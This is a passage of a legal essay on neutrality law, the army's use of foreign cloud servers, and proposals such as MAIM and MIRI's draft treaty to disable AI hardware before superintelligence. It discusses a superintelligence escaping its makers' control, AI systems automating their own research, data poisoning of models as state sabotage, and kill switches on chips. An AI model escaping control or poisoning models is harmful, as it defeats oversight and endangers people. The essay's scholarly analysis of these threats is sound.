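On 23 September 2025, two days before Microsoft's announcement, the economy minister told parliament that he could not judge whether the recordings were in the Netherlands. Microsoft had been unable to confirm this to him. According to *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Teunissen and Karremans, 2025), data-centre operators had no duty to report what kind of data they held, and the minister had no legal power to inspect it. EU law forbids governments from requiring hosting companies to search generally for illegal activity, but a company that learns of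 illegal content must remove it promptly. Prosecutors could also investigate crimes committed through Dutch servers.

These answers are a good defence for the period before the August reports, but a weaker one afterwards, because the government then had a specific allegation. A state cannot excuse a breach of international law by pointing to gaps in its own law. If Article 5 required the Netherlands to stop the army's use of the servers, parliament would have had to give somebody the power to find out about it.

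Dutch politicians argued mainly about complicity. In a motion put to parliament on 11 September, *Motie van het lid Teunissen c.s*, Teunissen (2025) warned that the Netherlands risked becoming complicit by facilitating the storage. The minister replied that complicity requires the state itself to help, which in the government's view it had not done. That is a reasonable answer about complicity, but it would not settle a complaint under neutrality law, which also covers what a state allows others to do on its territory.

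In 2026 the Dutch debated flights through their airspace, which the government could control more easily than data on servers. After some European countries closed their airspace to American flights connected with the war on Iran, the MP Laurens Dassen asked how many such flights were crossing the Netherlands. The government said it was not involved in the war and did not intend to close its airspace or bases. It declined, for operational reasons, to say whether aircraft bound for Iran had used Dutch airspace.

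In *Neutrality in the Sky*, Zoboli and Peetam argue that allowing such flights would not make the Netherlands a party to the war, because it would not directly harm Iran or give the Dutch a share in military decisions. But a state that stays out of a war must still prevent the warring sides from using its territory for military purposes. Zoboli and Peetam add that "qualified neutrality", the claim that a state may help the victim of aggression, could not justify helping the United States, which was not the victim.

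They also point out that foreign military aircraft need the defence minister's permission to enter Dutch airspace. A regulation gives NATO aircraft general permission, but the minister can withdraw it or attach conditions. The government therefore cannot claim that it lacks the legal power to act on military flights, as it did for stored data. If it receives a precise complaint about a flight and does nothing, Iran has a stronger claim that the Netherlands allowed the violation than it would have over a server whose contents ministers may not inspect.

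### The telegraph cables of 1898

Disputes over communications equipment owned by neutrals are older than cloud computing. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to two British companies, although Britain was neutral. Britain later claimed the cost of repairs for both companies, and a tribunal rejected both claims on 9 November 1923.

The Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company had spent £8,174 17s 9d on repairs. The award, reprinted in the United Nations' collection of arbitral decisions, held that the Americans were entitled to cut the enemy's communications and that if anyone owed the company compensation, it was Spain. The company had to carry official Spanish messages free, and the Spanish government appointed its managers and could block private messages that threatened state security. The tribunal therefore regarded the company's business as a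 Spanish public service with military value.

The tribunal gave most of its reasons in the companion award, *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd* (1923). The company ran a cable from Manila, then under Spanish rule, to British Hong Kong. When the Americans cut it in Manila Bay, Spain ordered the company to seal the Hong Kong end to stop them using it, and the company obeyed. The tribunal held that obeying this order on neutral soil was conclusive evidence that the company was working as part of the Spanish state.

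Abuwasel concludes from the Cuba award that companies are very unlikely to recover their losses from the states that bombed data centres in 2026. The award best supports this conclusion when the equipment is in enemy territory. Iran would probably owe Microsoft nothing for destroying servers in Israel that held Israeli military files, if the strike was otherwise lawful. Their neutral ownership would give them little extra protection.

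The award does not support destroying Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. In both cases the Americans cut the cables in Spanish-controlled waters, and Britain accepted the Manila cuts as a proper military measure. The tribunal had no reason to consider what the United States would have owed for a raid on the cable office in Hong Kong. Microsoft also differs from the telegraph companies because it had a commercial contract with the Israeli ministry, served many other customers in the Netherlands, and could stop serving a military unit against the army's wishes.

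The cable cases also suggest a practical alternative for a state facing an army that relies on foreign servers. It can attack the cables, exchanges and command posts in the army's own country without violating a neutral state's territory. When Spanish commanders in Manila were sending messages to Madrid through Hong Kong, the United States cut the line at the enemy's end rather than protest to Britain.

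### What the enemy could do

Iran's first step would be to protest to the Netherlands. The protest should identify the Israeli army's account as precisely as possible and explain how the army uses it, because a general complaint that Dutch data centres help Israel would give the Dutch government little to investigate.

Iran could then ask the Dutch authorities to stop this use of the servers. According to the minister, the government could not simply enter the data centre, but it could pass the evidence to prosecutors. Under EU rules, a hosting company is supervised by the member state where it has its main EU office, which might not be the Netherlands. These obstacles could take weeks to overcome, but the Netherlands would still be able to act, as Germany was in 2016.

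A request to the provider could work faster, since Microsoft needed no court order. Even so, 50 days passed between the first newspaper report and the cut-off, which is too long if the servers are helping to select targets for that night. Microsoft acted because it found evidence of a use that its terms prohibit. Those terms do not forbid all military work, so an enemy government that complained only of ordinary military planning would have a weaker case. An American company would also have little reason to help Iran. Journalists, shareholders and employees may have more influence over a provider than the enemy does.

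According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that European laws on companies' human-rights duties could also lead courts to order restrictions on services to Israel. Berger (2025) warns in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. Each cut-off may therefore reduce the number of military customers whose services providers can restrict.

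If these requests failed, Iran could expel Dutch diplomats, but it could take countermeasures only if the Netherlands had itself broken a duty. Völkerrechtsblog accepts proportionate countermeasures aimed at ending a violation of neutrality. If the army's use of the servers was a permitted service under Article 8, there would be no such violation.

A cyber operation to disable the army's account would still interfere with neutral territory. The *Tallinn Manual*'s definition of neutral infrastructure covers privately owned servers in a neutral country, even if the owner comes from a country at war. CCDCOE reports that the manual's experts thought states would be unlikely to let trivial side effects on a neutral country rule out an otherwise lawful attack. That view helps an attacker whose operation against a computer in Israel briefly slows a Dutch server, but it is much less help to one that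 deliberately breaks into the Dutch server.

Bombing the data centre would be a use of force against the Netherlands, and probably an armed attack on it. Article 10 lets a neutral state resist violations of its neutrality by force without committing a hostile act, so Dutch forces could shoot down the missile. To justify the strike, Iran would at least have to show that a serious and immediate attack on Iran depended on this building and that nothing else could stop the attack in time. Software guiding a raid already under way might meet that test, but an archive of recorded calls would not. Even if Iran met the test, it would still be disputed whether a state may ever use force in a neutral country that has attacked nobody.

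### When the work moves to another country

Unit 8200 seems to have lost little when Microsoft cut it off. Berger quotes Israeli military officials as saying that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the army's capabilities were not damaged. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* cites the Guardian's report that the unit quickly moved the data out of the Netherlands after the first article, reportedly to Amazon's cloud.

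The speed of such a move depends on how much data has to be copied. Copying 11,500 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take almost 11 days. A one-terabyte AI model would cross the same link in 80 seconds and could be working in another country within minutes if chips were available there. An archive can switch just as quickly if a full copy already exists abroad.

Moving a model rapidly between countries weakens the evidence for an attack on any one data centre. Iran might correctly establish at noon that the Israeli army's model was running in Middenmeer, but by half past twelve the army could be running it in another country, and a missile would hit the Netherlands after the model had left. Internet addresses are unreliable evidence of where a model is running, because a Dutch server may only be passing on answers from a machine in Ireland. It would also be hard to argue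 that a government knowingly allowed an operation that spent 20 minutes on its territory.

Giving notice also becomes difficult, because the work may have moved to Ireland by the time the Dutch government reads a warning, and the army may move it to a third country if Ireland is warned. The state under attack could warn several likely hosts at once, but each would need enough detail to act, and the army might learn of the warnings. Iran could argue that notice is therefore useless and that it is entitled to strike without giving any.

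That argument usually fails, because an army that can move its software after a warning can generally also restart a copy elsewhere after a bombing. The attack would then gain a few minutes, and continuing it would mean bombing one neutral country after another. A surprise strike has an advantage over a request only when the software or data has no copy elsewhere, because the strike could destroy it before the army had time to move it. The attacker would need good evidence that no copy existed.

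Abuwasel points out that many governments require sensitive public data to stay within their borders, so moving it abroad in an emergency may break the law. An army that already keeps its files in foreign data centres has probably accepted that risk. Losing its account could disrupt such an army more than losing one data centre, because a provider can disable the account in every country at once. The army would then have to find another provider, as Unit 8200 reportedly did.

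## Proposals to disable AI hardware before superintelligence is built

Some writers on AI policy want states to be ready to disable data centres in peacetime to stop a company or government from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. Two proposals are detailed enough to test against the law on the use of force. One is based on the expectation that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. The other is a draft treaty that would permit military action against forbidden AI projects.

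### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate.

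*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that if one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals will respond with "preventive sabotage". They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the proposal treats physical strikes as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests agreeing on inspections and building data centres in remote places, where a strike would endanger fewer people.

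MAIM is partly a prediction, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks into three steps, with an estimated chance for each. The steps are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent), that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent), and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 per cent that all three hold.

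Hendrycks and his co-authors not only predict this kind of deterrence but also recommend that states maintain it, and that recommendation needs a legal basis. Their word "preventive" is legally unfortunate, because most states consider preventive force unlawful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) offer a better legal argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They write that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, that pursuing dominance in this way "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence.

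### The draft agreement and Article XII

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training an AI model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetical steps in a computation. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

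Article XII lets parties enforce these limits through "Protective Actions". It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that, because of the scale and speed of the threat, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". An earlier version, *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, contains the same claim.

A party to the agreement may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to. The target need not be a party. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party taking action should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

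The permitted measures include:

- cyber operations to sabotage AI development;
- seizing chips or intercepting shipments of them;
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware;
- physically disabling particular facilities.

A party may not use these measures to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It must end the action once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or the acting party decides that the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

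These conditions are stricter than anything in MAIM, but they have two serious weaknesses. The word "imminently" applies to forbidden AI work, not to an attack. Another article presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the acting state would not have to prove that aim.

The review is also weak because the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. If the United States bombed a data centre, the Council could find the bombing unjustified only with American consent.

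Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 bombing of Iran, and Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 campaign against Iraq, as precedents. They say that precedents show only that a measure is feasible. These examples provide poor legal support for self-defence. The legal arguments for Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes were weak, and the United States and Britain justified Desert Fox by citing earlier Security Council resolutions, an argument that Russia and China rejected.

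### Whether building superintelligence is an armed attack

With no treaty in force, a state that bombs a rival's data centre and claims self-defence must first identify an armed attack. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's chief lawyer, and Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, consider American options against Chinese AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force.

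Corn and Jensen were writing about AI competition in general, but their reasoning also applies to superintelligence. Training a model changes numbers in a file. It doesn't send anything across a border or damage anything in another country. Even openly building weapons is not an attack. The International Court of Justice held in its Nicaragua judgment that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted.

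In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin argues that the Charter does little to regulate preparations for war, including the development of new weapons. He thinks this leaves a dangerous gap, and that international lawyers should start judging such preparations before a war begins. His proposals would make it easier to hold states responsible for what they build, but they also show how little present law regulates it.

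Hendrycks and Khoja reject the criticism that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power. This is a reasonable political argument, but the UN Charter does not recognise an "act of war" as a separate ground for using force, and a shift in the balance of power is not an attack. European governments used to go to war to keep a neighbour from growing too strong, which Article 2(4) now prohibits.

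They also argue that norms will adapt once governments understand the danger. That is possible, but it hasn't happened yet. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

#### A system that nobody controls

The draft agreement mainly addresses a different danger, that a superintelligence might escape its makers' control and kill people everywhere. This is even less like an armed attack, because no government would be attacking another. The danger is more like that from an unsafe nuclear reactor. A neighbouring country may demand that the operator shut the reactor down, and may claim compensation after an accident, but it has no right of self-defence against the risk of a meltdown.

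If a runaway system had begun to destroy things abroad, the victims would have a better argument for using force. Some lawyers think that an armed attack requires no hostile intention, so it might not matter that nobody had ordered the destruction. The victims would still have to show that a state was responsible for the system. People who fear superintelligence also say that bombing the data centre would probably achieve nothing by then.

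#### Private developers

Most advanced AI comes from companies, and Article XII covers any "other actor" as well as states. A government could not justify bombing a company's data centre by claiming that the host state was unwilling or unable to stop the project. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, explains that this disputed doctrine applies only where the private group has carried out an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the company does it irresponsibly.

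### The closing window

The best argument for striking anyway is that there may be no later chance. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state with sole control of superintelligence might neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and then do what it liked to those rivals. If nobody controlled it, everyone might die. In either case, the victims could no longer defend themselves. Bombing hardware is also useful mainly before training ends, since the owner can copy a finished model to another country within minutes. The last chance to use force effectively could therefore come well before anything that looks like an attack, and a law that made states wait for one could leave them unable to use their right of self-defence.

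If a threat counts as imminent when the last opportunity to stop it is about to pass, the case for disabling AI hardware before superintelligence is built is stronger than Israel's case for bombing the Osirak reactor. The possible harm is greater, and there may be no second chance to prevent it. Threats of retaliation have also deterred governments from using nuclear weapons for decades, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could cause harm without any government deciding to.

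But even on that reading, an attack has to be probable. A state that fears domination would need evidence that its rival intended to use superintelligence against it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, but the same is true of most powerful weapons. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, only a minority hold that preventive self-defence is lawful, and only a minority hold that a state must wait until it has been attacked. Force is necessary only if the state using it expects an attack from someone with both the capacity and the intent to strike.

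On the risk of an accidental catastrophe, Scher and colleagues cite many experts who think there is about a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. That would be an excellent reason to regulate AI very strictly, but allowing force in self-defence on that basis would permit far too much. Every country with an advanced AI laboratory would be a lawful target for every other country, and the United States and China would be entitled to bomb each other.

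In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard propose adjusting the requirement of necessity so that a state could act against a threat from embodied AI (AI built into physical machines) before the threat is imminent. They present this as a recalibration, which implies that the existing requirement does not allow it.

#### How long a forbidden training run takes

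The agreement's limits make it possible to calculate how much warning a state might get. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the agreement uses as its standard. At that rate, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations at full use | How easily states could find them, according to Scher and colleagues |
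|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this number |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |

No real training run uses its chips at full capacity, so these times are somewhat too short. Scher and colleagues also get two years for 16 chips. They assume that the chips run at half capacity but use less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

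The easiest sites to find therefore give the least warning. The agreement allows 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Executive Council calls for an inspection, but a developer with 100,000 chips could break the limit and finish the run long before then. No government is likely to detect the run, confirm what it is and send bombers within three hours, so a government would have to strike before the run started.

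If being close to the agreement's limit made a threat imminent, imminence would no longer limit the use of force. A data centre with 100,000 chips could always break the agreement within three hours, even when it is translating documents or recommending films, so it would be a lawful target at any time. Somebody with 16 chips would need two years, which is hard to call imminent and leaves time for the police to intervene.

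Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none was a superintelligence. A low limit is sensible in a precautionary treaty, but a state relying on self-defence has to point to an attack, and exceeding the limit is not an attack.

If the real danger began at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, the same 100,000 chips would need about 117 days at full use, so other governments would have months to respond. But the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in 81 days. For this reason, the agreement also restricts research, and a fixed number of operations would be a poor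 legal test for imminence.

### Alternatives to force and proportionality

Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about how quickly superintelligence could arrive once AI systems do all AI research, a process that Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, who helped draft the agreement, thinks it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which is "plenty of time to disrupt".

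If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the timing, the practical case for sabotage is stronger, but there is also plenty of time to negotiate, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council. That weakens the legal case for force, because a state must try promising alternatives first. If Abecassis is right, there is little time for alternatives, but a rival may not find out until it is too late to strike.

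Hendrycks and Khoja mention one alternative, blocking the supply chains for the best AI chips. They say these chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Refusing to sell chips or chipmaking machines is not a use of force. A state that fears domination could also steal its rival's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal one from an American company. Such theft might violate the other country's sovereignty, but it would narrow the gap without physical damage.

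The most obvious alternative to a strike is to offer to stop as well. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. A government that bombs its rival's data centres while expanding its own has not tried this. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2026 that the United States might strike to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence first. Self-defence does not cover a strike made for that purpose.

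Force must also have a good chance of working. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could rebuild, move the training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer for now: the most advanced projects need huge, hot buildings that are difficult to put underground. Still, if a strike delayed the project by a few months, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and it would be hard to describe each raid as the only way to stop an attack.

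#### How much force

Nearly any response looks proportionate when the feared attack is the end of humanity. The main restraints on using force against AI in self-defence therefore have to be the requirements of an armed attack and imminence, rather than proportionality.

It would still rule out some methods. If cutting a data centre's power supply would stop the training, destroying the building would be excessive. Delaney lists measures that China might conceivably take, up to exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country. Hospitals and water pumps would fail along with the AI chips, so this would not be the least force needed to stop a few data centres.

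The first missile would also start an armed conflict. In that conflict, a commercial laboratory training a general-purpose model for ordinary customers would not be a military objective. Its researchers are civilians, so killing them would be unlawful. Under Article XII, parties are to minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter because it forbids a strike that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission cannot succeed without that strike.

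### Proving what a rival is building

As in the oil platforms case, the state that used force would have to prove the facts that justified it. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why that would be difficult. A nuclear attack begins with an unmistakable event, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response. A state might hide a project underground or divide it among many sites. Even if the project is in plain view, rival states may not be able to tell how capable the AI is.

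Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors with no human involvement, would be a usable red line and would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines, noting that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response and that nobody has tested that threshold.

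Supporters of these proposals are probably right that states can find the biggest sites. Data centres are expensive to conceal and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. But a satellite can show only a large, hot building, which would look much the same whether the thousands of AI systems inside were doing research or answering customers' questions. To find out which, a rival would need a spy, an informant or an inspector inside. It might also need to read the laboratory's internal records to tell whether the research was fully automated or still directed by humans.

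A vague threat can help deter a rival by making it more cautious, but a state that bombs a data centre cannot legally justify the attack by saying that its rival crossed a line neither of them had defined.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state that protects its project against sabotage and refuses to be transparent gives others ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". This is the weakest part of their answer, because a state has a good defensive reason to fortify its data centres if its rivals have announced that they may attack them. Iraq and Iran also had reasons to protect their nuclear sites that were unrelated to an imminent attack.

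*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that it is very hard to predict how superintelligence will affect international relations, because both the technology and societies' responses are uncertain. A government might therefore prove that a rival was automating AI research but be unable to show that an attack would probably follow.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security has said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against Chinese AI. Iran, by contrast, struck the Amazon data centres before looking for evidence to justify the attack.

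### What a treaty could change

A treaty like the draft agreement would strengthen some of these arguments, though less than Article XII assumes. Most clearly, it would give parties much better evidence of what was happening in data centres, because chips would be declared and the buildings would have cameras and inspectors. It would also make building superintelligence a breach of international law, which it is not today.

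That breach would let other parties take countermeasures. They could suspend trade agreements with the offender or perhaps disable a training run by hacking, provided the operation did not amount to a use of force. They cannot take such countermeasures now, because AI development normally breaches no legal duty that would justify them.

#### Advance consent by parties

Consent makes force lawful, so parties could in principle agree in advance that others may destroy forbidden hardware on their soil. Under Article XII, the parties promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression or as a justification for force. But the article bases the right to act on self-defence and does not state that a party consents to attacks on its own territory. Consent to something as serious as bombing ought to be explicit.

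Even a state's explicit consent might not be enough to make the use of force against it lawful. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take "action" to restore the state of affairs the treaty had created. Turkey relied on this provision when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus had already argued that "action" did not include force, and that if it did, the treaty would conflict with the UN Charter.

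If the treaty did conflict with the UN Charter, the Charter would prevail under its Article 103. Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression.

Supporters of advance consent can answer that there is no conflict, because force that a state has agreed to is not force against that state. This is convincing if the government still agrees when the operation takes place, for example because it wants help against a company it cannot control, but much less so if the government has changed its mind and is resisting the operation by force. Many lawyers think that consent given years earlier cannot override a present refusal, since otherwise a state could permanently give up its protection under the Charter.

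Who makes the decision under a treaty also matters. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but only after the assembly of its members decides to do so. Under Article XII, any single party can decide that its own evidence is credible and attack. That arrangement looks much more like an exemption from the ban on force, and it would be harder to defend. If a Protective Action were unlawful, the target would probably keep its right to defend itself, despite its promise not to retaliate.

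A treaty would make bombing less necessary if it gave the parties an agreed way to switch chips off. Scher and colleagues suggest several methods, including kill switches that the United States and China would install in each other's data centres, and locks that would disable chips unless several parties kept renewing a licence. A country that used a switch in the agreed circumstances would be doing something the other had already accepted in detail.

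#### States outside the agreement

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If the United States and China agreed not to object to each other's strikes on a third country, that country would therefore keep all its rights under the Charter. If a strike was grave enough, the country could respond in self-defence and ask other states for help.

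Very wide membership would not automatically change this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the treaty gave no state a right to bomb their nuclear facilities. A treaty's rules can become customary law over time if states outside it also accept them. However, the countries most likely to be targeted are the least likely to accept them, and a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it.

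The draft also keeps Article XII in force against a state that withdraws. It requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The other parties could demand that it do so during that year, but once it has left, they can't rely on its former consent to justify a strike. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not need North Korea's consent.

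#### Security Council authorisation

Authorisation from the Security Council would be the strongest legal basis for using force against AI hardware. The Council can act under Chapter VII of the Charter once it finds a threat to the peace, and doesn't have to wait for an armed attack or show that one is imminent. In 2004 it declared in Resolution 1540 that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was such a threat, and it could make the same finding about superintelligence. Its binding decisions would apply to every member of the UN, including states outside the agreement, and would take priority over other treaties under Article 103.

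Article XII treats an appeal to the Council as one of several things to try before using force. A safer version would require the Council's authorisation for any use of force against a non-party. To save time, the Council could adopt a resolution as soon as the agreement takes effect, setting out what evidence would trigger action and who would check it.

The drawback is that the Council would never authorise force against the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, because each has a veto. But the draft agreement already assumes that the two are working together, in which case the Council could act against most other countries. If they are not, the agreement has failed whether or not the Council can act.

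### Sabotage below the level of force

States may prefer covert sabotage because, if it does not amount to force, they do not need to show an armed attack to justify it. Corn and Jensen examine data poisoning, in which an intruder secretly corrupts the data an AI model learns from. They consider this unlikely to be a use of force, and think carefully designed operations against Chinese AI could avoid breaking any rule of international law.

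Their conclusion depends on what the sabotage does. If the poisoned model merely performs badly and its developers have to retrain it, nothing has broken. But sabotage can have effects later and elsewhere. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly let the Soviet Union obtain sabotaged software that eventually caused a pipeline disaster. If a poisoned model is later used to control a power grid, people could die in an accident that the saboteur should have foreseen.

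The ban on intervention is a more serious obstacle here than it was to deleting Islamic State propaganda, because a state is free to choose its own technology policy. Corn and Jensen accept that data poisoning might be coercive if the United States meant it to dictate China's actions.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use sabotage under MAIM to communicate growing alarm, so that a rival abandons its most dangerous work. Such sabotage is an attempt to change the other government's policy, which is very close to the definition of coercion. Spoiling a training run without any demand or explanation would be easier to defend under the ban on intervention, but it would deter rivals much less.

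Many of the governments that regard sovereignty as a binding rule would probably also say that sabotage violated it if a company had to replace its chips as a result. The state responsible might plead necessity, but that defence requires an imminent peril. In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. A danger that many experts consider around 10 per cent likely does not meet that standard.

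Low-level sabotage can also provoke a much larger response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. It is unclear how the United States would respond to sabotage of its AI. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no American office is responsible for deciding how to deter threats such as sabotage or theft of AI models, and researchers still need to work out which legal powers the government has to respond.

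Covert methods may not remain available. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI companies could eventually make their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, leaving rivals able to threaten them only with missiles. Governments would then have to choose between doing nothing and using the method hardest to justify in law.
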